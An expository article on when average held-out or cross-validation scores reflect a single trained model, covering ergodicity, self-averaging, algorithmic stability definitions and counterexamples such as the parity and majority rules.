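# Ergodicity and algorithmic stability: when an average held-out score tells you what a learning algorithm will do

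## What an average held-out score is meant to estimate

Ergodicity and algorithmic stability are two conditions under which an average can represent a single case. In mathematics, a process that unfolds over time is ergodic if its average along one long run equals its average over many independent runs. In machine learning, a learning algorithm is a procedure that takes a set of training examples and returns a fitted model, and it is stable if removing or replacing one example changes the result little. Both conditions are relevant to the usual way of judging a learning algorithm, which is to train it on part of a data set, test the fitted model on the rest, repeat this over several random divisions and average the scores. Statisticians who study this practice write a great deal about stability but seldom mention ergodicity.

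A small medical data set shows why an average held-out score needs interpreting. Kucukakcali, Akbulut and Sarici (2026), in *Comparison of Internal Validation Strategies for Estimating Machine Learning Model Performance*, used the records of 165 liver-cancer patients from a Portuguese hospital, 63 of whom died within a year of diagnosis. One of their models was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. For each of six random divisions of the data, they trained it on 80% of the patients and tested it on the other 33. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The six scores ran from 0.731 to 0.892, with a mean of 0.792.

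The average held-out score of 0.792 comes from six forests, each trained on a different set of 132 patients. A hospital that wanted to use the method would probably discard all six and train a seventh on all 165 patients. The score might estimate how well that seventh forest would perform, how well a typical forest trained on 132 patients of this kind would perform, or only how well these particular six perform.

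The spread is no easier to interpret. Each test set held about 13 deaths and 20 survivors. With so few patients, the usual approximation gives an AUC near 0.79 a standard error of about 0.085, even for a single fixed forest. Six equally good forests could therefore produce a range of 0.16 through chance differences between their test sets alone. More patients help only somewhat. *Classification of recurrence status after surgical treatment of chronic subdural hemorrhage* (Hamou, Kernbach and colleagues, 2026) used data from 564 patients to try to predict who would need a second operation for bleeding around the brain. Over twenty random divisions of the data, the AUC ranged from 0.640 to 0.804, with a mean of 0.707. The paper's 95% interval for a single test set of 142 patients, 0.590 to 0.772, is wider than that range.

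### Model risk and algorithm risk

A loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ is a number that measures how bad the prediction $f(x)$ is when the truth is $y$, such as the squared error, or 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Examples come from a distribution $P$, which gives the probability of each kind. They are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) if they all come from the same $P$ and none carries information about the others. A held-out set consists of examples not used in training. Many algorithms make random choices during training, such as the initial weights of a neural network or the order of the data, and a seed is the number that fixes those choices.

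Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, separate two quantities that people often run together. Let $\hat f_n$ be the model that an algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ returns from $n$ training examples. Its model risk is its expected loss on a new example from the same distribution:

$$R_P(\hat f_n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\hat f_n(X), Y) \mid \hat f_n\right].$$

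The algorithm risk is the average of the model risk over all the training sets of size $n$ that $P$ could have supplied, and over seeds:

$$R_{P,n}(\mathcal{A}) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_P(\hat f_n)\right].$$

Model risk varies with the luck of the training set, while algorithm risk is a single fixed number for a given algorithm, distribution and $n$. (The AUC compares patients in pairs, so no single patient has a loss, but both quantities carry over with a pair in place of an example.)

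The two can lie far apart. Imagine an algorithm that returns a model with 10% errors from half of all training sets and a model with 30% errors from the other half. Its algorithm risk is 20%, and no model it ever returns has that error rate. Suppose now that someone trains it once and tests the result on $m$ fresh examples. The score has the algorithm risk as its mean, and its variance is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(\hat f_n)]}{m} + \mathrm{Var}\left(R_P(\hat f_n)\right),$$

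where $\sigma^2(f)$ is the variance of the loss of model $f$ from one example to the next. The first term is test-set noise, the kind that plagues 33 patients, and a larger test set shrinks it towards zero. The second term is the spread of model risk across training sets, and no amount of testing touches it. With 10,000 test examples the score of the imaginary algorithm will land very close to 10% or very close to 30%.

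Luo and Barber call the question of how well a fitted model performs EvaluateModel, and the question of how well the algorithm performs EvaluateAlg. An analyst about to deploy one model needs to answer EvaluateModel. A researcher proposing a new method needs to answer EvaluateAlg, because the claim is that the method will do well on other people's data too. In Luo and Barber's example of confusing the two, a paper claims that logistic regression performs well on a problem, which is a claim about an algorithm, but supports it with a held-out test of one fitted regression. That test addresses only EvaluateModel, for which a modest held-out set suffices. EvaluateAlg can be infeasible to answer for anyone who can only run the algorithm and observe its output.

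A company that retrains the same model every month gets a new draw of the model risk each time, so it needs to know both the algorithm risk and how widely individual draws vary around it.

### What cross-validation averages over

Cross-validation is the systematic form of repeated splitting. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, traces the underlying idea to 1931, when Larson pointed out that people ordinarily use a regression equation on data other than those behind it. Stone and Geisser turned it into a general method in the 1970s. The analyst cuts $N$ examples into $K$ equal parts $S_1, \dots, S_K$, trains a model $\hat f^{(k)}$ on everything outside $S_k$, computes its average loss on $S_k$, and averages the $K$ results:

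$$\hat R^{\mathrm{CV}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{i \in S_k} \ell\left(\hat f^{(k)}(X_i), Y_i\right).$$

With one example per part, so that $K = N$, this is leave-one-out cross-validation. The six random divisions of the liver data are an example of a related method, Monte Carlo cross-validation, in which the number of times each patient appears in a test set is random.

Each of the $K$ models learns from $n = N(1 - 1/K)$ examples, so the natural target is the algorithm risk at that $n$. O'Connell and Speiser (2026) adopt this target in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, and they note that earlier work differs. Austern and Zhou (2020) also centred their theory on the expected performance, but Bayle and colleagues (2020) built an interval for the average risk of the $K$ models from one particular run, which changes with the data. Neither target is the risk of the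 final model, which the analyst trains on all $N$ examples. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, therefore advises stating the target explicitly. It also warns that if each model in the assessment trains on only half the data, its error can look worse than that of the final model.

O'Connell and Speiser prove an exact formula for the variance of a cross-validation score and separate it into two parts. Split noise comes from how the data are divided. Sampling variance comes from which data set was collected, and for a given training fraction it is the same under every splitting scheme. $K$-fold cross-validation does better than Monte Carlo splitting under their formula because it tests every example equally often. In the liver study, each patient had about a one-in-five chance of being in any given test set, so roughly a quarter of the 165 patients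 were probably never tested.

More splits reduce split noise but not sampling variance. Two random training sets of 132 patients drawn from the same 165 share about 106 patients, so the six forests were far from independent draws. *Model validation in machine learning* concludes that repeatedly partitioning one data set does not show how the score would vary across fresh data sets.

Even so, the average can estimate one particular model's error better than that model's own held-out score does. In *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 17,379 hourly records of bike rentals. They developed models on 300 records and used the remaining 17,079 to measure each model's true error almost exactly. They trained a random forest on some of the 300 and estimated its squared error in two ways, from its own score on the rest of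 the 300 and from the average score over this split and forty other random ones. Most of the scores in that average therefore came from other forests. When most of the 300 records were used for training, the average was substantially closer to the true error. When most were used for testing, the forest's own score tended to be closer. With 80 records for training and 220 for testing, the two estimates were about equally accurate, missing by 2,050 and 2,040 on average against a true squared error of 17,665.

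Pan and colleagues then combined the two estimates. They treated the model risks as draws from a normal distribution with variance $\tau^2$, wrote $\sigma^2$ for the test-set noise in the forest's own score, and used the weighted mean

$$\frac{\sigma^{-2}\,(\text{own score}) + \tau^{-2}\,(\text{average score})}{\sigma^{-2} + \tau^{-2}}.$$

If models from different training sets hardly differ, $\tau$ is near zero and nearly all the weight goes to the average, but if they differ a lot, the average carries little information about any one of them. In the 80/220 case, the combination cut the miss modestly, to 1,940. However, the method treats the forty-one models as independent draws even though all were trained on the same 300 hours, so $\tau$ may understate how much forests trained on fresh data would differ.

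### Ergodicity, and why i.i.d. data do not need it checked

Each of these scores uses an average over examples that came in one sequence in place of an expectation over everything $P$ could produce, a step that people rarely examine. Ergodic theory is the mathematics of that step. A time average is the mean along one realisation of a process, while an ensemble average is the mean over many independent realisations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ergodic Hierarchy* (2011) illustrates the time average with a player's mean winnings over three Saturdays of the lottery, and the ensemble average, which it calls the space average, with the mean height of the pupils in a school. Unlike an ensemble average, a time average can depend on where the process started.

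In 1931 the mathematician George Birkhoff proved the theorem that connects them. Take a stationary process $Z_1, Z_2, \dots$, meaning one whose statistical properties do not change over time, and any quantity $g$ with a finite mean. Then for almost every realisation the time average of $g$ settles down to a limit, and if the process is ergodic that limit is the ensemble average:

$$\lim_{m \to \infty} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} g(Z_i) = \mathbb{E}[g(Z_1)] \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

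"Almost every" allows for exceptions with a total probability of zero. A fair coin could come up heads forever, and the average would then stay wrong, but that sequence has probability zero. A stationary process is ergodic if its possible states cannot be split into two regions, each with positive probability, such that a run that begins in one never enters the other. A process that picks one of two sources at random at the start and stays with it is not ergodic, because a single run shows only one source, however long it lasts.

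I.i.d. data are always ergodic. "The Ergodic Hierarchy", an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ranks five increasingly strong kinds of randomness. Ergodicity is the weakest and Bernoulli systems, the counterpart of independent draws, are the strongest, so every Bernoulli system is ergodic. If $g$ is the loss of a fixed model $f$ and the data are i.i.d., Birkhoff's theorem reduces to the law of large numbers, so the average loss on held-out examples converges to the model risk of $f$.

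But the limit is the risk of that one model. Estimating the algorithm risk by averaging takes far more data. One would cut a long i.i.d. stream into blocks of $n + 1$ examples, train a new model on the first $n$ of each block and test it on the last. The resulting losses are i.i.d. with the algorithm risk as their mean, so their average converges to it. Luo and Barber build a simple test this way. A data set of about $n$ examples provides only one block. With i.i.d. data, then, the doubtful assumption is that different training sets give models with much the same risk.

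### Self-averaging and stability

Physicists have a name for the property in doubt, because they face the same problem with disordered materials, where every sample has its own random impurities. A quantity is self-averaging if its value in one large sample is close to its mean over many samples. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) gives a standard sufficient test. Let $\mathcal{O}_M$ be the quantity in a system of size $M$; it is self-averaging if its relative variance

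$$\mathcal{V}_M = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathcal{O}_M)}{\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{O}_M]^2}$$

goes to zero as $M$ grows. For a learning algorithm the quantity is the model risk, the samples are training sets, and the size is $n$. The imaginary algorithm with error rates of 10% and 30% has a relative variance of 0.25, and if the two halves persist at every $n$, more data will never make it self-averaging. An algorithm that alternates between 0.1% and 0.3% errors has the same relative variance, though few users would mind, so the absolute spread deserves a look as well.

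Calling an algorithm "ergodic" across training sets is an analogy, because training sets do not follow one another in time. The exact term is self-averaging. Theorists have often taken this property for granted. *Neural Networks*, a statistical-physics review of learning, skips the averaging across training sets on the ground that each one will typically produce the same outcome. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning*, however, identifies two mechanisms by which the fluctuations in a neural network can fail to vanish, and proposes that learning is strongest at the boundary where self-averaging breaks down. If that conjecture holds, some of the best networks are at the point where an average starts to become a less reliable guide to the individual case.

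Algorithmic stability offers a reason to expect self-averaging. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, describe it as a matter of how sensitive an algorithm is to a change in a single training example. Anyone can turn one training set into an entirely different one by $n$ such changes in succession. If each changes the risk by a tiny amount, and the changes partly cancel, the total stays small. Luo and Barber state the result for algorithms without internal randomness. Let $\beta_2$ be the root-mean-square change in the loss on a new test point when one training example drops out (the largest such value over the $n$ positions). Then

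$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\left(R_P(\hat f_n) - R_{P,n}(\mathcal{A})\right)^2\right]} \le \sqrt{n}\,\beta_2.$$

This requirement is strict. With 10,000 training examples and a loss between 0 and 1, a $\beta_2$ of 0.001 guarantees only that model risk typically lies within 0.1 of algorithm risk. Guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 requires a $\beta_2$ of 0.0001. The bound is an upper limit, so a less stable algorithm may still be self-averaging, but this argument doesn't guarantee it. Luo and Barber add that even fairly simple algorithms often vary too much to qualify.

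The version of stability matters too. Average stability is the change in loss from replacing one training example, averaged over training sets and over which example is replaced. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, shows that it exactly equals the expected gap between test loss and training loss. This identity concerns an expectation, and the treatise notes that average stability alone does not immediately give a high-probability statement about a single training set.

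### Four averages

People let at least four different averages stand for a single outcome, and they need a different justification for each.

- Over data points. The mean loss on a held-out set stands for how a model will do on the cases it meets next. Ergodicity applies here in its exact sense. I.i.d. data satisfy it, though only for cases from the same distribution; the 165 patients in Portugal give no such guarantee for a hospital elsewhere.

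- Over training sets. A cross-validation score stands for the one model in hand. The condition is self-averaging, and stability is the usual argument for it.

- Over seeds or training steps. The mean over ten seeds stands for the next training run, and this is an ensemble average over reruns on the same data. The mean over the last thousand steps of a single run is a time average, so "ergodic" has its exact sense again, provided the training process has become stationary. Error bars from cross-validation may leave seeds out altogether. O'Connell and Speiser hold them fixed or average over them, so their variance covers only the data and the splits, whereas Luo and Barber's algorithm risk does average over seeds.

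- Over episodes. An episode is one complete stretch of an agent's activity, such as a game or a trade. Developers commonly report the mean reward over many separate episodes, but an agent in use goes through its episodes one after another. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, a paper on a classic puzzle about gambling, describes the choice behind this. The probability of a single event gets its meaning from a collection of similar events, and one can imagine that collection as parallel universes, as Fermat and Pascal did, or as a sequence in time. If the result of one episode sets the stakes of the next, the two averages can point in opposite directions.

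## A learning rule for which leave-one-out testing is always wrong

Stability is the usual argument for using a cross-validation score to judge a particular trained model, and a toy learning rule shows how wrong the score can be without it. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) includes the rule as an exercise. A fair coin decides every label, 0 or 1, so nothing in the data helps to predict one. The rule ignores the inputs and adds up the training labels. If the sum is odd, it returns the model that always predicts 1, and if the sum is even, the model that always predicts 0. Both models are wrong on half of all new examples, so the model risk for every training set and the algorithm risk are both 50%.

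Leave-one-out on $N$ examples has only four cases:

| Sum of all $N$ labels | Label left out | Sum of the rest | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| odd | 1 | even | 0 | wrong |
| odd | 0 | odd | 1 | wrong |
| even | 1 | odd | 1 | right |
| even | 0 | even | 0 | right |

If the total is odd, all $N$ predictions are wrong, so the leave-one-out error is 100%. If the total is even, all are right, so the error is 0%.

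A sum of fair coin flips is odd half the time, so over many data sets the leave-one-out estimate averages 50%, which is the true error. But on every data set the estimate is off by 50 percentage points, whether there are ten labels or a million. Correcting one wrong label, even among a million, moves the estimate between 0% and 100%.

The $N$ predictions are all right or all wrong together, so the $N$ tests amount to one test repeated $N$ times. Each prediction is right with probability 1/2, as it would be on fresh data. The average of $N$ independent results would have variance $1/(4N)$, but this average has variance 1/4 for every $N$. Its relative variance, which physicists use to measure self-averaging, stays at 1. The model risk is the same for every training set, so perfect self-averaging of the model risk does not guarantee that the score self-averages.

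Leaving out two examples at a time fixes the problem for this rule. The result on one example then depends on the total and on the label of the other example left out with it. Because that label is an independent coin flip, the $N$ results are uncorrelated and their average has variance $1/(4N)$, the same as for $N$ fresh test examples. Larger parts work equally well. The exercise is titled "Failure of k-fold cross validation", but the failure occurs only when each part contains exactly one example.

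### Definitions of stability, tried on the parity rule

Formal definitions of stability compare the models that an algorithm returns from two nearly identical training sets, but they differ in what has to stay nearly the same. Let $\hat f_n$ be the model trained on $n$ examples, $\hat f_{n-1}$ the model trained after removing one of them, and $\hat f_n'$ the model trained after replacing one, picked at random, with a fresh draw from $P$.

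**Hypothesis stability** concerns the predictions. The idea goes back to Devroye and Wagner in 1979. In the form given by Kearns and Ron (1997), in *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation*, an algorithm has hypothesis stability $(\beta_1, \beta_2)$ if

$$\Pr\left[\,\Pr_X\big(\hat f_n(X) \neq \hat f_{n-1}(X)\big) > \beta_2\right] \le \beta_1.$$

The condition requires that, with probability at most $\beta_1$, removing an example changes more than a share $\beta_2$ of the predictions. The parity rule fails this badly because half the time the removed label is a 1, and then every prediction flips.

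**Error stability** concerns only the risk. Kearns and Ron introduced it because hypothesis stability rules out too much. An algorithm may hover between two very different models with nearly equal error and jump from one to the other as data arrive, which does no harm if the error is all that matters. Error stability $(\beta_1, \beta_2)$ requires

$$\Pr\left[\,\big|R_P(\hat f_n) - R_P(\hat f_{n-1})\big| > \beta_2\right] \le \beta_1.$$

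The parity rule meets this condition with both numbers equal to zero, because its risk is always 50%. So an algorithm can have perfect error stability even though its leave-one-out estimate is always wrong by 50 percentage points.

**Uniform stability**, which Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced in 2002, is the strictest. Kutin and Niyogi (2002), in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*, state it for replacement: the loss on any test point $z$ may change by at most $\beta$, for every training set, every example replaced and every replacement,

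$$\big|\ell(\hat f_n, z) - \ell(\hat f_n', z)\big| \le \beta \quad \text{always.}$$

(Here $\ell(f, z)$ is the loss of model $f$ on the example $z$.) The parity rule has $\beta = 1$, the worst value possible for a loss between 0 and 1. This does not by itself show that the rule is bad, because, as Kutin and Niyogi point out, any algorithm whose models output only two hard labels has $\beta = 1$ unless it returns the same model every time. Uniform stability suits algorithms whose output is a number that changes smoothly with the data. Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that regularisation, which penalises complicated models during fitting, achieves a $\beta$ of order $1/n$.

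**Centred loss stability** comes from Kumar, Lokshtanov and colleagues (2013), in *Near-Optimal Bounds for Cross-Validation via Loss Stability*, who call it simply loss stability. They subtract the model's own risk from each loss, $\ell'(f, z) = \ell(f, z) - R_P(f)$, and define

$$\gamma = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(\ell'(\hat f_n, Z) - \ell'(\hat f_n', Z)\big)^2\right],$$

where $Z$ is a new test example. Because of the subtraction, a general improvement or decline of the model leaves $\gamma$ unaffected; $\gamma$ registers only changes in which examples the model gets wrong. When the parity rule receives a replacement, its prediction flips with probability 1/2, and each flip moves the centred loss by 1. That gives $\gamma = 1/2$, and no algorithm with losses between 0 and 1 can do worse.

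Without the subtraction, the same expression is mean-square stability, an older measure. A short calculation in Kumar and colleagues' paper shows that it splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(\ell(\hat f_n, Z) - \ell(\hat f_n', Z)\big)^2\right] = \gamma + b^2, \qquad b^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(R_P(\hat f_n) - R_P(\hat f_n')\big)^2\right].$$

So $b$ is the root-mean-square change in model risk when one example is replaced. The parity rule has $b = 0$ and the largest possible $\gamma$. $b$ limits how much model risk varies from one training set to the next, and $\gamma$ limits how strongly the folds of a cross-validation agree by accident.

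### What Kearns and Ron add to error stability

Kearns and Ron knew that error stability alone was too weak, and their own counterexample shows that leave-one-out testing can fail even without noisy labels. The inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to $M-1$, with $M$ even and all equally likely, and every true label is 0. The algorithm adds up the training inputs to get a total $t$, and its model assigns 1 to an input $x$ if the remainder of $t + x$ after division by $M$ is below $M/2$. Each such model is wrong on exactly half the inputs. Leaving out $x_i$ lowers the total to $t - x_i$, and testing on $x_i$ adds it back, so every test depends on the same $t$ and the leave-one-out error is again 0% or 100%.

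Limiting the variety of models does not help either. The usual measure of variety is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. It is 2 in Kearns and Ron's example and 1 for the parity rule, which chooses between only two models.

Their theorem adds a condition on the training error, the error on the examples used for fitting. Leave-one-out must seldom fall much below it. If the VC dimension is $d$, the algorithm has error stability $(\beta_1, \beta_2)$, and leave-one-out falls short of the training error by $\gamma_2$ or more with probability at most $\gamma_1$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the leave-one-out estimate lies within

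$$\frac{1}{\delta}\left(3\sqrt{\frac{(d+1)\left(\ln(9N/d) + 1\right)}{N}} + 3\beta_1 + \beta_2 + \gamma_1 + \gamma_2\right)$$

of the true risk. The parity rule breaks the added condition. Its training error is close to 50%, and half the time leave-one-out gives 0%.

Algorithms that minimise training error always satisfy the condition, with $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = 0$. Suppose that the model fitted to all the data makes $e$ errors, one of them on example $i$. It makes $e - 1$ errors on the other examples, so the model fitted without example $i$, which minimises the error on those examples, makes at most $e - 1$ errors there. If that second model also got example $i$ right, it would make at most $e - 1$ errors on all the data, which contradicts $e$ being the minimum. So it gets example $i$ wrong. This holds for every example the first model gets wrong, so the leave-one-out error is at least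 as large as the training error.

For such algorithms, Kearns and Ron also prove the error stability that the theorem needs. The resulting guarantee is weak in practice. With $d = 1$ and a million examples, it places the leave-one-out estimate within 0.48 of the true risk on 90% of data sets. They called such results sanity-check bounds because the aim was only to show that the leave-one-out estimate is not much worse than the training error.

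### How much the model risk varies

The quantity $b$ leads directly to a bound on the variation of model risk across training sets. The tool is the Efron–Stein inequality, which Rakhlin, Mukherjee and Poggio (2005), in *Stability Results in Learning Theory*, use to analyse learning algorithms. Let $\Gamma$ be any quantity computed from independent draws $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$, and let $\Gamma_i'$ be its value after a fresh draw replaces $Z_i$. Then

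$$\mathrm{Var}(\Gamma) \le \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[(\Gamma - \Gamma_i')^2\right].$$

Two facts lie behind it. The variance of a function of independent inputs is at most the sum, over the inputs, of the average variance that comes from redrawing that input alone. And the variance from redrawing one input is half the mean squared difference between two independent draws of it. With $\Gamma = R_P(\hat f_n)$, the $n$ terms average $b^2$, so

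$$\mathrm{Var}\left(R_P(\hat f_n)\right) \le \frac{n b^2}{2}.$$

If replacing one example typically changes the risk by $b = 1/n$, the standard deviation of model risk is at most $1/\sqrt{2n}$. For $n = 1{,}000$ that is about 0.022, so if the algorithm risk is 20%, the model risk would usually be between about 16% and 24%. If $b$ is as large as $1/\sqrt{n}$, the bound is 0.71 at every sample size, which is too large to be useful. This bound needs only the risk to change little, so increases in loss on some test points may offset decreases on others, whereas Luo and Barber's bound needs the loss on each test point to change little.

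An algorithm can look very stable under single replacements and still fail this test. Suppose its model has a 10% error rate if the training set of 1,000 examples contains at least one of a certain rare kind, and a 30% error rate otherwise. If that kind makes up 0.069% of the data, half of all training sets contain at least one. Only about one replacement in 1,440 changes the risk, but each such change is 0.2, so $b$ is about 0.0053 and the bound on the standard deviation is 0.118. The actual standard deviation is 0.1. Someone who tried a hundred random replacements would most likely see no change and conclude that the risk was the same for every training set.

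### The gap between training and test error

A model's error on its own training examples is usually too low. The proof that the expected gap equals the algorithm's average stability takes two lines. All the examples come from the same distribution, so the expected training error is the expected loss of $\hat f_n$ on the single example $Z_1$, which was in its training set. The expected risk is the expected loss on a fresh example $Z$. Exchanging the names $Z$ and $Z_1$ changes no expectation, so the risk is also the expected loss on $Z_1$ of the model $\hat f_n'$ that trained on $Z$ in its place. Subtracting gives

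$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_P(\hat f_n) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\hat f_n, Z_i)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\hat f_n', Z_1) - \ell(\hat f_n, Z_1)\right].$$

For the parity rule, both terms on the right are 1/2 with two or more training examples, so the expected gap is zero. The rule's training error is a good estimate of its true error. With 100 examples, the training error is typically off by 5 percentage points, as a fresh test set of 100 would be, while the leave-one-out estimate is off by 50.

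Rakhlin and colleagues describe a rule with the opposite behaviour. Every true label is 1, and the rule predicts 1 for inputs in its training set and 0 for all others. If the inputs are real numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, a new input practically never matches a training input. The training error is 0% and the true error is 100%. Leave-one-out testing correctly gives an error of 100%, because each left-out example is as new to the model as any future one. Removing an example changes the prediction only at that example's input, so hypothesis stability is perfect, while average stability is as bad as it can be.

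Uniform stability, unlike average stability, also covers individual training sets. By Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem, as Kutin and Niyogi state it, the gap between true and training error exceeds $\tau + \beta$ with probability at most

$$2\exp\left(\frac{-\tau^2 n}{2(n\beta + M)^2}\right),$$

where $M$ is the largest possible loss. With $M = 1$, $\beta = 1/n$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the gap exceeds 0.201 on fewer than 1.4% of training sets.

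### From stability to the error of cross-validation

Hypothesis stability is enough to make leave-one-out accurate. Devroye and Wagner's theorem, as restated by Kearns and Ron, shows that the leave-one-out estimate is within $\sqrt{(1/(2N) + 3(\beta_1 + \beta_2))/\delta}$ of the true risk with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Nearest-neighbour rules, which predict from the most similar training examples, have hypothesis stability.

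For $K$ parts, Kumar and colleagues proved a bound that shows more clearly where stability enters. Let $d_k$ be the average loss on part $k$ minus the true risk of the model tested on it. The cross-validation score then misses the average risk of the $K$ models by the mean of the $d_k$, and

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k\right) \le \frac{1}{K}\mathrm{Var}(d_1) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)\gamma.$$

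The argument runs as follows.

1. The variance of the mean is exactly $\frac{1}{K}\mathrm{Var}(d_1) + (1 - \frac{1}{K})\mathrm{Cov}(d_1, d_2)$. If the $K$ tests were independent, only the first term would remain, so the covariance is the price of reusing data.
2. The covariance reduces to a pair of examples, $z_1$ from part 1 and $z_2$ from part 2. It is the mean product of two centred losses: the loss on $z_1$ of a model that trained on $z_2$, and the loss on $z_2$ of a model that trained on $z_1$.
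3. Suppose a fresh example takes the place of $z_1$ in the training set of the model tested on $z_2$. Then $z_1$ enters the product only as a test example, and since a centred loss averages to zero over test examples, so does the product. The same holds with the roles exchanged. Subtracting such products therefore changes nothing, and the covariance becomes the mean product of two differences, each the change in a centred loss when one training example is replaced.
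4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean product of two quantities is at most the product of their root-mean-square sizes. Both sizes are $\sqrt{\gamma}$ here, so the covariance is at most $\gamma$.

For a very stable algorithm, the $\gamma$ term is negligible. Take the rule that always predicts the mean of its training values, with squared error as the loss and normally distributed data of variance 1. Replacing one value shifts the mean by about $1/n$, and $\gamma$ is $8/n^2$. With 1,000 examples in ten parts, $\gamma$ is about 0.00001 and the first term is 0.002, so treating the ten parts as independent changes the bound by only about half a percent. For leave-one-out on the parity rule, the bound is close to 1/2 and the actual variance is 1/4. The effect of $\gamma$ depends on its size relative to the variance of the score, a comparison that relative stability makes explicit.

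The bound applies to the average risk of the $K$ models. To estimate the risk of the final model, trained on all $N$ examples, an analyst also needs that risk to be close to the average, so removing a whole part of the data from training must change the risk only slightly.

### How many parts to use

Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025), in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, put both requirements into one formula. Let $\tilde R$ be the average risk of the $K$ models, $R$ the risk of the final model, and $\hat L_1$ and $\hat L_2$ the average losses on two of the parts. The mean squared error of the score as an estimate of $R$ is

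$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\tilde R - R)^2\right] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat L_1, \hat L_2) + \frac{\bar\sigma^2}{N} + C.$$

They call the first term squared loss stability. The third is ordinary test-set noise, where $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average variance of a model's loss across examples. The correction $C$ is small if model risk varies little across training sets. The best $K$ depends on whether the first or the second term dominates.

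In one of their examples, the first term dominates. Each input is a list of $d$ digits from 0 to $q - 1$, where $q$ is a prime number, and the label is the remainder when a fixed weighted sum of the digits is divided by $q$. The algorithm picks at random one of the weighted sums that fit all its training examples. With fewer than $d$ examples, many sums fit, and a wrong one gives the right label for only a fraction $1/q$ of new inputs. With slightly more than $d$ examples, almost always only the true sum fits. For $q = 7$, $d = 90$ and $N = 100$, five-fold cross-validation trains on 80 examples and gives an error near 86%, although the final model is almost certainly perfect. Leave-one-out trains on 99 and gives an error near zero.

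The majority rule points the other way. It returns the model that always predicts the more common training label. With coin-flip labels its risk is always 50%, so the first term is zero and the covariance decides. Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger worked out the covariance exactly, and the formula gives these typical (root-mean-square) misses for 100 examples:

| Way of estimating the error | Typical miss, in percentage points |
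|---|---|
| Fresh test set of 100 | 5.0 |
| Two-fold cross-validation | 6.4 |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 7.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 15.0 |

About 8% of such data sets contain exactly 50 labels of each kind. Removing any example from one of these puts that example's label in the minority, so every prediction is wrong and the leave-one-out error estimate is 100%. On these data sets, this sensible rule behaves like the parity rule.

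Hypothesis stability would lead to the wrong choice here. Removing half the data changes the majority far more often than removing one example does, yet two-fold cross-validation is the most accurate of the three. *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger, 2026) shows that with two parts, Kumar and colleagues' bound exceeds the true error for this rule by a factor that grows like $\sqrt{N}$. The paper proposes the majority rule as a minimum test for any future theory of cross-validation.

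The 2026 paper extends the result to every algorithm that chooses, from a set of at least two different classifiers, the one with the fewest training errors. If all the data share a single input on which two of the classifiers disagree, and a coin flip decides which of their two labels each example gets, the algorithm picks a classifier that predicts the majority label. So for each such algorithm there is a distribution on which the mean squared error of $K$-fold cross-validation is at least of order $\sqrt{K}/N$. On the same distribution, even the best choice of $K$ gives a mean squared error about 1.64 times that of a fresh test set of $N$ examples. This is a worst case, in which there is nothing to learn from the data. If 80% of the labels were 1, a near-tie among 100 examples would be extremely rare and the extra error would almost disappear.

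Algorithms that do not minimise training error can do worse. The 2025 paper constructs a rule that divides the label sums into bands of width $\sqrt{m}$, where $m = N/K$ is the number of examples in each part, and alternates its prediction from one band to the next. For large $m$ and at least three parts, the covariance is about $0.042/m$ however large the shared training data are. A single part has variance $0.25/m$. Averaging over ten parts reduces the variance to about a quarter of that, whereas ten independent tests would reduce it to a tenth. Even a hundred parts reduce it only to 18%. With $m = 1$ the bands are one label wide and the rule is the parity rule. Leaving out two examples at a time fixes the problem for the parity rule, because its bands then no longer match the size of the parts, but for every number of parts there is some rule whose bands do match.

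### Poor stability and a perfect score

Kearns and Ron also claimed the converse, that leave-one-out cannot be accurate without error stability. Nachum and colleagues found a mistake in the proof. It assumes that if returning an example to the training set sometimes lowers the risk, doing so never raises the risk. But both can happen, and the increases and decreases can cancel.

In their counterexample, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label is 1 for inputs above one half. Let $p$ be the share of 1s among all $N$ labels. Given the full data set, the algorithm returns a model that predicts 1 on the interval from $1/2 - p/2$ to $1 - p/2$. This model wrongly predicts 1 on a stretch of length $p/2$ and 0 on another of the same length, so its risk is $p$. Given any smaller training set, the algorithm returns the model that always predicts 0. In cross-validation that model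 is wrong on exactly the examples labelled 1, so the score is also $p$ and matches the full-data model's risk on every data set. But the always-0 model has a risk of $1/2$, so with $N = 2$, removing one example changes the risk by $1/4$ on average.

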